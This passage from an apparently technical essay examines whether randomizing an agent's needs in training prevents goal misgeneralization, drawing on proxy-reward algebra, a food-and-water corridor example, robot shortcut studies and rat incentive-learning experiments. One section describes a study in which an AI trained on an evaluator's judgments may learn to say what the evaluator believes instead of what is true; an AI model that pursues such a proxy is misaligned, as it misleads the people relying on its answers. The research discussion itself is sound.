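The signal must also identify the need, because an agent that senses only its total drive has no basis for choosing between food and water. Keramati and Gutkin (2011) analyse a related case, in which a learner adapts values stored in one internal state to another by multiplying them all by the ratio of the two drives. When the drive rises, every action becomes more attractive but their order stays the same, so the agent pursues its old choice more vigorously. The adjustment is exact only if all the needs have grown in the same proportion.

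Giving the agent its full internal state makes the learning problem larger. If an agent has four needs and each can take ten values, every external situation becomes 10,000 situations. Keramati and Gutkin warn that this can make learning practically impossible, but add that a suitable network could exploit the fact that hunger doesn't change how the outside world works. A commenter on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* is less worried, because an agent has far fewer needs than its environment has features. The small networks used by Dulberg and colleagues learned to regulate four continuous levels at once.

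### A drive as one more variable

Another commenter on the same essay questions whether a changing reward is a distinct kind of thing. In the commenter's first example, the odds of three slot machines change from time to time without warning, and after each change a player makes bad choices until it learns the new odds. In the second, the odds stay the same, but the machines give out food, friendship and rest, and the player's needs change without its being able to sense them. It makes the same bad choices for the same length of time. A light showing the current odds would help in the first case, just as a sense of hunger or tiredness would in the second. The commenter concludes that the two problems are equivalent, even though only one seems to involve a changing reward.

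The argument holds for any drive that affects reward, and it is consistent with Millidge's point that a need-dependent reward can be rewritten as a fixed one. Drive randomization is therefore a kind of training diversity, so general results about training diversity apply to it. For example, an agent that is almost never thirsty in training has little incentive to learn what to do about thirst.

Varying a drive may not be as useful as varying something else, even if the two are equivalent as descriptions of a task, because goal misgeneralization depends on what a particular network learns. A variable's prominence in the input can matter, as with the extra input channels for the dish in Cheese on a Dish. A hunger level that appears as a single number beside thousands of pixels might therefore influence learning less than its effect on reward would suggest. The commenter also expects faster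 learning when the variables affect reward smoothly, and some ways of varying a drive change reward more smoothly than others.

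## Which false correlations drive variation can and cannot break

Varying a drive changes how much each outcome is worth, but not where the outcomes occur or what they look like, so the blue wall in the earlier example still predicted food. There seems to be no published analysis of this limit for goal misgeneralization. The algebra that follows is elementary, and the corridor is an invented example.

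### When the proxy and the goal always coincide

Suppose an agent has $n$ needs, and write its reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(s,d) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent reaches, $\phi_i(s)$ is the amount of resource $i$ it gets there, and $d_i$ is the weight its current drive puts on that resource. Now give each resource a proxy feature $\psi_i(s)$. For food, $\phi$ might be "there is food here" and $\psi$ "this is the blue wall". An agent that has attached its needs to the proxy features acts as if its reward were $\tilde r(s,d) = \sum_i d_i\,\psi_i(s)$. The two rewards differ by

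$$r(s,d) - \tilde r(s,d) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,\bigl(\phi_i(s) - \psi_i(s)\bigr)$$

If every proxy feature equals the true feature in every training state, each bracket is zero, so the sum is zero for any drive state. The two rewards therefore agree in every training state, however many drive states the trainer samples.

The argument also holds when reward isn't a weighted sum. Under the homeostatic rule, the surroundings affect reward only through what the agent consumes. If standing at the blue wall always comes with a meal of 2 units, then attributing those units to the wall gives the same reward at every energy level as attributing them to the food.

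Drive variation does rule out proxies that ignore the drive. Suppose the agent has learned a fixed score $g(s)$ for each state, such as "the blue wall is good". This score can match the reward under two different drives $d$ and $d'$ only in states where

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - d'_i)\,\phi_i(s) = 0$$

which are the states where the change of drive makes no difference to the reward. At the blue wall it makes a large difference, so the fixed score fails there.

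Variation can also separate resources that the agent would otherwise treat as interchangeable. If food and water have equal weight throughout training, "be at any coloured wall" fits the reward perfectly, because both walls give the same reward. It stops fitting once the weights differ. If an agent has $n$ needs and $\tilde r$ matches the true reward under $n$ drive settings, none of which is a weighted sum of the others, then $\tilde r$ must match on each resource separately. With two needs, one setting with only hunger and one with only thirst are enough. Further settings may help the agent learn to respond smoothly to its needs, but they don't rule out any more proxies of this kind.

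These results concern reward functions, and policies are harder to pin down, since two different rewards can call for the same actions.

### A corridor with food and water

An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. In training, food is always at the right end and water at the left, and the agent has time to reach only one of them. It is hungry in half the episodes and thirsty in the other half, and it can sense which. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the resource it needs. The table shows the average reward of three policies in training and in two kinds of test.

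| Policy | Training | Sides swapped | Sides random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go right when hungry, left when thirsty | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Go to the needed resource | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the agent were hungry in every training episode, "always go right" would also earn 1.0. Adding thirsty episodes halves that rule's reward, so training discourages it. But the *side rule*, "right when hungry, left when thirsty", earns as much as going to the needed resource. The agent may therefore learn to respond to its needs without learning anything about food or water.

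After the swap, an agent that follows the side rule goes to the wrong end every time and scores 0, while an agent that ignores its needs and always goes right still reaches the correct end half of the time by luck. A test that reports only average reward could therefore make drive variation look harmful.

To separate the side rule from the intended goal, the trainer has to move the resources. Suppose a fraction $q$ of training levels place them at random. The side rule is right in half of those levels and in all the others, so it earns

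$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

With $q$ at 2%, the side rule earns an average reward of 0.99, compared with 1.0 for going to the needed resource. The two policies differ only on levels where the sides are swapped, which make up $q/2$, or 1%, of training. The side rule loses all of its reward on those levels, so its shortfall is the largest that the first theorem from Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to correct the agent, but it would have been too little in some of the maze games.

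The side rule earns $1 - q/2$ whether the trainer makes the agent hungry in 10% of episodes or 90%. This qualifies the earlier point that a trainer can set the share of distinguishing situations directly by varying needs. That works for "always go right", but for the side rule the share depends entirely on where the resources are.

Making food unpleasant for a full agent does not break a correlation between food and location, even though reward then follows the food's effect on the body. If the earlier meal, worth +20 to a hungry agent and −4 to a full one, is at the right-hand end of the corridor in every level, the agent can earn full reward by going right when hungry and keeping away from the right when full. In the algebra above, aversion is a negative weight, which still gives zero when multiplied by zero. If the trainer then swaps the sides, a full agent that learned to go by side will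 avoid the harmless water and may walk into the food.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

A recent definition covers the corridor exactly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment *ambiguous* between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde U$ if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution $\sigma$:

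$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U] \quad \text{for all } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

The other objective *substantially diverges* if, under some possible distribution, every policy that maximizes it does very badly on $U$. If both conditions hold, and the training method does not favor some agents that are optimal in training over others, then by their lemma the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. The lemma does not give a probability for this.

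If the agent is always hungry, its behavior in the corridor is consistent with at least three objectives: getting food, reaching the right-hand end, and getting whatever it needs. Adding thirst rules out the first two, but the agent could still be learning to go to the side associated with its current need rather than to get what it needs. These two objectives lead to opposite ends when food and water swap sides.

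Under the definition, the ambiguity ends if even one training level in a million has the sides swapped, because the side rule is then no longer optimal. But by the theorem from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training can still end with the side rule when the loss from using it is that small, so a trainer needs to go well beyond removing the formal ambiguity.

Friedl and colleagues developed the definition to study honesty, and their main case shows that the problem also arises outside corridors. Developers train an AI system to answer questions, and an evaluator rewards the answers it judges to be true. Which answer earns reward depends on the question, much as what earns reward in the corridor depends on the agent's need. If the evaluator is right about every training question, then "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator believes" earn the same reward on all of them. Asking more kinds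 of question doesn't separate the two as long as the evaluator stays right. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn, the problem is worse, because agreeing with the evaluator then earns more reward than saying what is true.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that if no available situation separates the proxy from the goal, trainers may need a different kind of method, such as having the agent recognize unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do.

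### Looking for what stays the same

A family of machine learning methods looks for relationships that hold across varied conditions, on the theory that false ones will change. The best known comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). In the paper's example, a program learns to tell cows from camels using pictures that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. It can go by the landscape, but then it fails on cows at the beach. If the pictures come from two countries, one with 80% of its cows on grass and the other with 90%, the link between cows and grass varies between the countries while the shape of a cow stays the same.

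The method looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input, meaning a selection or recombination of its features, such that a single classifier $w$ on top of it is optimal in every training environment $e$:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w}\, R^{e}(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

where $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. Grass fails this test, because the best way to use it differs between the two countries.

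Treating each drive state as another country would not help the method tell food from the right-hand end of the corridor, because the two always occur together, as if every cow in both countries stood on grass. Both bring reward every time when the agent is hungry and never when it is thirsty. Because these relationships vary, the method would reject food as well as the right-hand end as a predictor of reward. The pairing of a need with whatever meets it does stay the same across drive states, but "hunger and food" is no more stable than "hunger and the right-hand end".

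*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes this kind of failure in general terms. If the training environments aren't diverse enough, a learner can't identify the correct invariant relationship from them. And when several predictors are invariant, the one that does best in training may do worse elsewhere.

The method's guarantees hold only under strict conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a relationship found in training will hold in all environments if it is linear, the noise is independent of the true causes, and there are enough training environments. The number of environments must exceed $d - r + d/r$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the rank of the representation (roughly, the number of independent features it keeps). With 10 dimensions, that is more than 7 environments at rank 5 and more than 19 at rank 1. The environments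 must also differ in a technical sense, so two random halves of the same data count as one. They report that two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they have no proof for nonlinear relationships, which are what neural networks learn.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, are more pessimistic. They study features whose link to the correct answer changes between environments, like the grass. In their linear model, the method succeeds only if there are more training environments than such features. Otherwise it relies on some of these features, and a predictor that uses only these features can even have a lower training error than the correct one. In the nonlinear case, they construct a predictor that is nearly identical to the correct one on the training data. But on almost every example from an environment sufficiently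 unlike those in training, it does no better than a predictor produced by ordinary training.

Both proofs are about predicting labels rather than about agents that act, so they apply to drive randomization only by analogy. They still show that an extra drive state helps separate food from its location only if it changes the correlation between them. Drive states never change that correlation in the corridor, so for this purpose any number of them is equivalent to a single environment.

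### Where changing needs take the agent

So far we have assumed a fixed set of training states, but an agent goes to different places when its needs change. It may then reach states where the proxy and the goal differ, even if the trainer hasn't changed the environment.

An agent that is always hungry, in episodes that end when it eats, never sees the right-hand end of the corridor without food. If episodes instead continue after a meal and the food takes time to grow back, an agent whose needs change might eat, cross the corridor to drink, and return hungry before the food has regrown. It then finds no food and gets no reward, which is evidence that the place alone is worth nothing. If eating is a separate action, a full agent can also stand at the right-hand end without eating, so being there no longer always coincides with getting food.

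This indirect effect depends on the world containing such states. If the food reappears at once, the right-hand end will always have food, however much the agent wanders. No experiment seems to have measured how much varying an agent's needs helps in this way.

Evidence suggests that the range of routes an agent takes affects what it learns. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes *policy confounding*, in which an agent's own behaviour creates false correlations. Once an agent settles on a policy, it keeps seeing the same sequences of states, so features that happen to occur together along those routes become interchangeable. A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), uses the term "habits" for the resulting shortcuts, which work only on the agent's usual routes.

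The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal. At the start, the agent receives a green or purple signal, and it can remember what it has seen. The reward is +1 for reaching the matching goal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for each step. A trained agent takes the upper route after a green signal and the lower route after a purple one. From then on, its location indicates which signal it received, so it can forget the signal and still reach the correct goal.

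The researchers then added ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a standard method that learns only from the current policy's experience, could no longer choose the correct goal. During training, their scores on the icy maze rose and then fell as they settled into fixed routes.

This maze is a small example of drive randomization. The trainer draws the goal at random, independently of the layout, and tells the agent what it is, yet the agent stops using this information. The goal is independent at the start of an episode, but it becomes correlated with where the agent goes as the agent acts on it.

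Showing the agent its drive at every step should reduce the problem but may not remove it. In another maze, the agent could always see which row it was in, yet it learned to ignore that input because its usual route never used the bottom row. Changing the drive partway through an episode addresses the problem more directly, because an agent that heads right because it is hungry and becomes thirsty on the way can't infer its need from its location.

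Suau and colleagues also tried several ways of widening the agent's experience:

- **Learning from old experience.** DQN, a method that stores past experience and reuses it, did well on the icy maze when it kept the last 100,000 steps. With only 10,000, its performance fell, because the store soon contained nothing but the agent's settled routes.
- **Continued exploration.** DQN with the small store could still handle the ice if it kept taking random actions 10% of the time.
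- **Random disturbances.** Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze. It was not enough in another, where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door and had learned to treat being near the door as a sign that it already had the key.

Varied needs might widen an agent's experience more than random actions do, because they give it reasons to travel to distant places rather than just wander off its path. This is a conjecture, and the mazes in these experiments were deliberately simple.

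### When needs go along with the surroundings

Varying the drive can also create a new false correlation. Suppose the corridor's walls are brown whenever the agent is hungry and white whenever it is thirsty. The policy "go right on brown, left on white" then earns full reward without using the drive. If the trainer swaps the colors, so that the agent is hungry between white walls and thirsty between brown ones, this policy earns no reward.

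*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar set-up with robot models, which receive camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. In one simulated task, the instruction was to place a cube on a mat to the robot's left or right. During training, the background was brown for every "left" instruction and white for every "right" one. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, four of the five models followed the background in every trial and never succeeded. Those four had learned to ignore the instruction, which specifies what to do, as a drive signal would.

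The fifth model, SmolVLA, never followed the background, but it was also largely unable to pursue the correct goal, succeeding in only 5% of the crossed trials. All five models trained on the same demonstrations, so the correlation in the data doesn't fully determine what a model learns. Replacing the part of SmolVLA that interprets images and language was enough to make it follow the background.

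Gerigk and colleagues reduced the problem with a method called *task scrubbing*. A small extra network is trained to predict the task from the model's visual features, while those features are adjusted to make its predictions fail. This makes the visual cue unreliable, so the instruction becomes easier to follow than the cue. On a real robot, one model had followed the cup's colour and the background in every crossed trial. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in all of them. The method needs a label for each task, which a trainer who samples drives already has. It doesn't always work, and it sometimes lowers performance on familiar combinations.

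These robots learned by imitating demonstrations, not from reward, so the results are indirect evidence about drives. In imitation learning, the correlation is already in the data, whereas an agent that learns by acting can create it.

More variety can make this kind of confound worse. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a robot model on simulated tasks and increased the number of camera viewpoints from 2 to 10, giving each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. The extra viewpoints didn't help because the model could identify the task from the viewpoint. Similarly, a trainer who adds ten drive states, each with its own scenery, adds ten new shortcuts.

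The condition that matters is statistical independence. If $d$ is the drive and $v$ is any feature of the surroundings, training should satisfy

$$p(d, v) = p(d)\,p(v)$$

Needs that rise and fall by themselves violate this, because they depend on where the agent has been. In the grid world from Dulberg and colleagues, the level of resource $i$ after $t$ steps is

$$h_{i,t} = h_{i,0} - c\,t + \sum_{k=1}^{t} \rho_i(x_k)$$

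where $c$ is the loss per step and $\rho_i(x_k)$ is the amount of the resource at the location $x_k$ that the agent reached on step $k$. The better the agent gets at feeding itself, the less often it will be very hungry next to plenty of food. It could then learn to tell how hungry it is from the scenery, and it would have little experience of situations where the scenery is misleading.

Independent draws remove the correlation only at the start of an episode. It returns as the agent moves and eats, which is another reason for short episodes or fresh draws mid-episode. The trainer also has to draw a new drive each time a level repeats. If each of a few hundred fixed levels kept the drive it first received, the agent could memorize which levels to act hungry in.

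Making needs fully independent of surroundings may not always be practical, for instance when a robot can run low on power only far from its charger. Another result from Xing and colleagues suggests that partial mixing can help. They trained a real robot arm on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and it succeeded in only 20% of trials that paired an object with the other's viewpoint. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success on those trials rose to 75% and the robot stopped choosing its task by viewpoint, even though each original object still appeared from only one. By analogy, letting one need occur in every kind of surroundings might weaken the link an agent learns between its other needs and their surroundings.

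Animals are also affected by how needs are paired with circumstances. In an experiment by Aw and colleagues, described in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, animals learned to get food by one action when hungry and by another when nearly full. Afterwards they preferred the action learned while hungry, even when no longer hungry. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* reports consistent results for starlings, pigeons, fish and grasshoppers. In training, each option had come with only one level of need, and the animals kept valuing it according to that need after the need had changed.

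## What animal experiments show about changing needs

Psychologists have given rats experience under more than one need and then tested their behaviour, to study how hunger and thirst control what the animals have learned to do. None of them set out to test whether an animal was pursuing a proxy goal, but these experiments are the nearest thing to deliberately varying a learner's needs and measuring what it does later.

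### Hunger and thirst as cues

Drive randomization can only work if the learner can use its current need as a signal for what to do, as rats can. In 1933 the psychologist Clark Hull reported that rats slowly learned to take one path through a maze when hungry and another when thirsty. Both paths led to the same end box, so only the rat's own state indicated which one to take.

*Motivation and Learning* (Leeper, 1935) describes seven experiments, most of them in mazes where rats had to take one route under one motive and a different route under another. The motives alternated irregularly from day to day, so a rat couldn't succeed by switching routes each day. Leeper's rats learned much faster than Hull's when food and water were in separate places. A likely reason is that they could learn where the food and water were instead of having to associate a turn with a bodily feeling.

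These mazes are much like the corridor with food at one end and water at the other, so a rat that always picks the correct route may only have learned which way to go when hungry and which when thirsty. The maze studies show that a need can control a choice, but they don't show what the animal is trying to get.

Old habits can also persist when an animal's needs change. In food-preference tests, Young (1949) concluded that one of two conflicting preferences was a persistent habit based on how palatable the foods had originally been. The other was still forming and agreed completely with the rats' known bodily needs. Young's group tried several times to produce opposite preferences by changing only the apparatus, but failed whenever the rats had had equal practice. If artificial agents behave similarly, a trainer would do better to vary needs from the start than to add them after the agent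 has formed habits.

### Learning what food is worth when full

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food while hungry may keep pressing when it is full. To test whether the rat has adjusted, experimenters disconnect the lever so that no food arrives. The rat then can't discover during the test that it no longer wants food, and has to rely on what it already knows.

Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, recounts several experiments of this kind by Bernard Balleine, Anthony Dickinson and others. In Balleine's first study, from 1992, rats trained while hungry still pressed the lever frequently when tested full, unless they had earlier had a chance to eat the food while full. Likewise, rats trained while full pressed slowly when tested hungry, as if they didn't know the food would now be worth more.

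In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, Dickinson and Balleine (1994) argue that an animal has to learn how much an action's outcome is worth under a given need by consuming the outcome while it has that need. They call this *incentive learning*. They say the need doesn't directly change the value that the animal assigns to the outcome.

In another experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them while they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. Before learning this, some of the rats had pretraining sessions in which pellets and sugar water arrived from time to time, with no lever or chain present.

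| Need in pretraining | Need when learning to press and pull | Need in the test | Pressing for sugar water, compared with pulling for pellets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | Hunger | Thirst | No more often |
| Hunger | Hunger | Thirst | No more often |
| Thirst | Hunger | Thirst | Much more often |

The rats in the middle row had the same extra sessions with pellets and sugar water as the rats in the last row, but the sessions didn't help them because they had been hungry throughout. The extra sessions were therefore not enough by themselves, and the rats needed to have drunk the sugar water while thirsty.

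These experiments are the closest known analogue of drive randomization. A rat that has drunk sugar water only when hungry acts as though the sugar water were worth the same under every need. Varying the drive rules out this kind of fixed score, and the rats corrected theirs after drinking sugar water under a second need. Their behavior showed the correction in a test that gave no further feedback, which is what a trainer would want from an agent after training.

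The rats' training differed from drive randomization in two important ways. First, the lever and chain were absent from pretraining, so the rats never practised pressing while thirsty. They had to combine the knowledge that sugar water is good when thirsty with the knowledge that the lever brings sugar water. An artificial agent that learns only a direct link from observations to actions has no obvious way of combining them, so it would have to press the lever under both needs during training, as it would under drive randomization. Second, the experimenter set the rats' needs in blocks instead of repeatedly drawing them at random.

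The biggest difference is that the test measured only whether the rats wanted sugar water at the right times. Nobody moved the sugar water from its usual place, so the test didn't show whether the rats were after the sugar water or something that always came with it. For the corridor, the experiment supports the claim that varying needs defeats "always go right", but it doesn't test the side rule.

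### When the extra experience is unnecessary, or not enough

Rats don't always need the extra experience. Byrnes reports that when Shipley and Colwill used more dilute sugar water in 1996, they failed to reproduce the thirst result because their rats adjusted immediately. Dickinson and Balleine then saw the same immediate adjustment with dilute sugar water. They suggested that the dilute solution tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. If so, ordinary life had already varied the relevant need, and what the rats learned carried over to a similar drink but not to a much sweeter one. A trainer may therefore not have to pair every need with every outcome, but how far learning carries over will depend on which outcomes the agent treats as similar.

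Balleine's 1992 study also found that a change in hunger can affect two actions by the same rat differently. To eat, a rat had to press the lever and then open a flap to reach the food. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but didn't open the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap. Opening the flap, the last step before eating, responded to the new need without incentive learning, while pressing the lever did not.

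The smell of food behind the flap could explain this, but a more systematic study in 1995 confirmed the general pattern. Incentive learning had a slight effect on actions with almost immediate consequences and a larger effect on actions with more distant ones. One correct response doesn't guarantee that the others are correct, as with the CoinRun agent, whose value estimate and policy had learned different proxies. A test of drive randomization should cover the early steps of a task as well as the last one, because an agent might refuse food it doesn't need and still spend its time travelling to it.

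Long training can cause another failure. Byrnes cites a 1982 experiment by Adams in which heavily overtrained rats did not work less for a reward when its value fell. Byrnes's explanation is that after enough repetitions the action itself becomes attractive, and the rat no longer has the outcome in mind. Artificial agents often train for many millions of steps, but the experiment doesn't show whether they fail for the same reason.

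### The salt experiments

The incentive-learning results suggest that a learner must have experience under a new need before it can act on that need. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports an experiment suggesting that such experience is not always necessary.

Twelve rats were placed in a chamber where three metal levers could come out of the walls. Each time the first lever appeared, a sound played, and the rat immediately got a squirt of salt water in its mouth through an implanted tube. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, which rats find disgusting. A second lever, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever,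 sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the brain signals of severe sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds and sniffed, grasped and gnawed it, even though every time they had tasted salt that strong, it had been unpleasant. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they continued to ignore the third lever, so the drugs had not just made them more active.

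Later that day the researchers gave the rats the salt water again. The rats showed 40 times as many signs of enjoyment, such as licking their paws, as on any earlier day. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the lever and partly avoided it again, though they had not tasted the strong salt water since the day of the test.

In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf had already found that sodium-depleted rats pressed more on a lever previously paired with salt, and later experiments reported similar effects for flavours and places associated with salt. Robinson and Berridge add that a cue can go from strongly repulsive to strongly attractive in one step. They acknowledge that earlier training with the sugar lever may have helped by teaching their rats that a metal lever can be attractive.

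The rats had only ever experienced one sodium state, yet they responded appropriately to another at the first opportunity. If learners in general did the same, drive randomization would be unnecessary for getting an agent to respond to its needs. But an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would not respond this way. Its value estimate for the salt lever would be negative, and since its sodium level had never varied, it could not have learned from training that the level mattered.

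But the rats, though flexible, still followed a false correlation. They gnawed a metal lever that contained no salt and had never delivered any when touched. The new need raised the lever's value because the lever had always accompanied salt, just as hunger would raise the value of the blue wall. This limits what the result can offer as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, though it isn't a flaw in the experiment, since Robinson and Berridge were studying attraction to cues.

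### Planning, built-in circuits or flexible values

To describe the change, Robinson and Berridge use a formula in which the current bodily state adjusts a learned value at the moment the rat meets the cue:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the value learned in the past and $\kappa$ represents the current need. In the normal state $\kappa = 1$, so its logarithm is zero and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. If sodium deficiency raises $\kappa$ to 20, its logarithm is about 3 and the sum in brackets becomes about +1. Multiplying −2 by 20 would make the lever more repulsive.

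The formula doesn't explain how the need changes the value of only the right cue. Adding 3 to every lever's value would have made the rats approach the third lever too. The rat must somehow connect the lever with saltiness, and saltiness with its lack of sodium. Robinson and Berridge say the rat uses a remembered sensation of salt, separate from any memory of how good or bad the salt was. There are at least three views of how this could work.

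One possible explanation is planning. A commenter on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* suggests that the rat imagines the outcome and how it would feel. But every memory the rat had of this outcome was unpleasant, so a planner that relied on remembered values would stay away. The planner would need to work out what salt would be worth now. In an earlier essay that he has since marked as outdated, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes grants that a planner could behave as the rats did if it could use the true reward function to evaluate hypothetical situations. But he doubts that a brain could do this, because its reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, hormones and large calculations in several regions, which the brain can't run for an imagined situation.

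Byrnes's own explanation is that, in training, the rat's brain learns to predict certain bodily events from what the rat is thinking, and the sight of the lever comes to trigger a prediction of salt. That prediction goes to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where an innate circuit combines it with the body's sodium level. If sodium is low and salt seems imminent, the circuit marks whatever the rat is considering as worth doing. In this account, the drugs changed the innate response to the learned prediction without changing the prediction itself.

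This could also explain why thirsty rats didn't press for sugar water. Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily events fade quickly when a delay or distraction comes first. The salt arrived the instant its lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press, walk to the drink and open a flap. A broader learned estimate of how well things are going can influence the lever press despite the delay, but it comes from experience, and these rats had never had sugar water while thirsty.

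A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas fits this account. In Byrnes's simplified version, rats could get salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For half the rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, this was reversed. When the experimenters made the rats sodium-deficient and disconnected the lever and doors, both groups pressed equally often, even though pressing had produced salt water for only one of them. The deficiency made the rats press more, as did having tasted more salt water in training. Byrnes thinks that just being in the cage triggered a weak expectation of salt, which encouraged the rats to do something, and the lever was an obvious thing to try.

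Millidge disagrees that the salt result requires planning. In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, he argues that the brain keeps separate value estimates for different kinds of reward and combines them according to current needs. The rat could then learn how strongly the lever predicts salt while salt has negative value, and the lever's value would become positive without new learning once salt became desirable. He points out that needs change throughout the day, so if only planning could handle these changes, the brain's simpler learned responses would constantly push the animal towards outdated actions. He also notes that insects, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their needs.

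The insect argument shows that need-dependent behaviour can be simple, but not that rats solved this problem in a simple way. The brain measurements are also inconclusive. Robinson and Berridge found that the lever and the sodium deficiency together raised activity in deep reward areas, most of all in part of the nucleus accumbens, but also in part of the prefrontal cortex.

The incentive-learning results are harder to explain with Millidge's view. If rats had a separate value estimate for fluid that extended from the drink back to the lever press, thirst should have made them press for sugar water straight away. One could reply that such estimates don't extend very far back, but that brings the theory close to Byrnes's short-range predictions. Byrnes told Millidge the two ideas were at least loosely similar. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of an animal's flexibility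 comes from this mechanism and how much comes from learning under different needs.

Byrnes also raises the possibility that the rats were slightly short of salt now and then while growing up. Their feed probably tasted slightly salty, so they could have generalized from those occasions. Byrnes doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but if it were true, the salt experiment would be another case of learning from varied needs, as with sugar water.

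### What artificial agents lack

Commenting on Byrnes's 2020 essay, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that the rats attracted to salt had never been sodium-deficient before, but that earlier rats had experienced similar states during natural selection, which was in effect their training phase. On that view, the rats' needs did vary during training, over many generations. Yudkowsky's main point was to warn that natural selection rewarded the spread of genes but produced rats with complicated internal machinery and no concept of spreading their genes. Generations of varied needs gave rats a good response to sodium deficiency without giving them the goal that selection had been rewarding.

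A newly built artificial agent has no such ancestors. Unless its designers add something equivalent, it is like the rats that had never drunk sugar water while thirsty, and the obvious remedy is to give it experience under other needs. Dickinson and Balleine make the same distinction within the rat, where cues can affect behaviour under a need even if the animal has never encountered the outcome under that need, but the animal has to learn the value of an action's outcome while in that state.

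Designers could instead try to build the equivalent. Byrnes suggested in 2020 that a separate module could learn to recognize what an agent is expecting, so that reward could depend on those expectations, though he was unsure whether this was a good idea. An artificial agent also has an advantage over a brain, because its reward may be a short formula based on its internal levels, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning, and a planner can easily apply such a formula to imagined outcomes. Such an agent could respond correctly to a thirst it has never experienced, though it would still depend on its own predictions of where the water is.

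The design of the incentive-learning experiments is easier to apply to artificial agents than the results are. A trainer could give one group of agents experience of an outcome under a second need, give another group equally long experience of it under the first need only, and then test both with learning switched off. That would separate the effect of varied needs from the effect of extra training. The test would also have to move the food, which the rat experiments didn't do, to show what the agents are pursuing.

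## Training one policy under many goals or reward weights

The rats in the incentive-learning experiments experienced each need in a separate block of sessions, but an artificial agent can train under a different goal in every episode, or under a different reward for each step stored in its memory. Engineers do this to make agents learn faster, or to let a user steer them after training by changing an input. Their experiments therefore measure performance and steerability, not goal misgeneralization.

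### Value estimates that take a goal

An ordinary value estimate $V(s)$ predicts the future reward from a state $s$ under one fixed reward function. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) builds on several earlier methods that remove this restriction. Schaul and colleagues proposed one of them in 2015, the universal value function $V(s, g)$, which takes the goal $g$ as a second input. A single network can then estimate how good a state is for reaching many different goals, possibly including some it was not trained on.

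An agent that is still learning rarely reaches its goal, so most of its attempts earn no reward. Hindsight experience replay (2017) lets the agent learn more from these failures by *relabelling* them, which means calculating the reward the recorded experience would have earned under a different goal. If a robot arm aims for one spot and reaches another, the trainer reuses the recording as a successful attempt at the second spot.

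Successor features, also from 2017, suit rewards that are weighted sums of features. The agent learns how much of each feature its current policy will collect in the future. Multiplying these amounts by new weights and adding up the results gives the value of that policy under a new reward, with no further training.

### Reward bases

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, use the same arithmetic to explain how animals could adapt to hunger or thirst immediately. This is the detailed version of the proposal in *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* that the brain keeps separate value estimates for different kinds of reward. Each kind of reward $r_i$ has its own estimate $V_i$, and a drive $m_i$ sets how much that reward matters at the moment. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and constant drives, the value of the weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their values:

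$$\begin{aligned}
V_m^{\pi}(x) &= \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_i m_i\, r_i(x_t)\Bigr] \\
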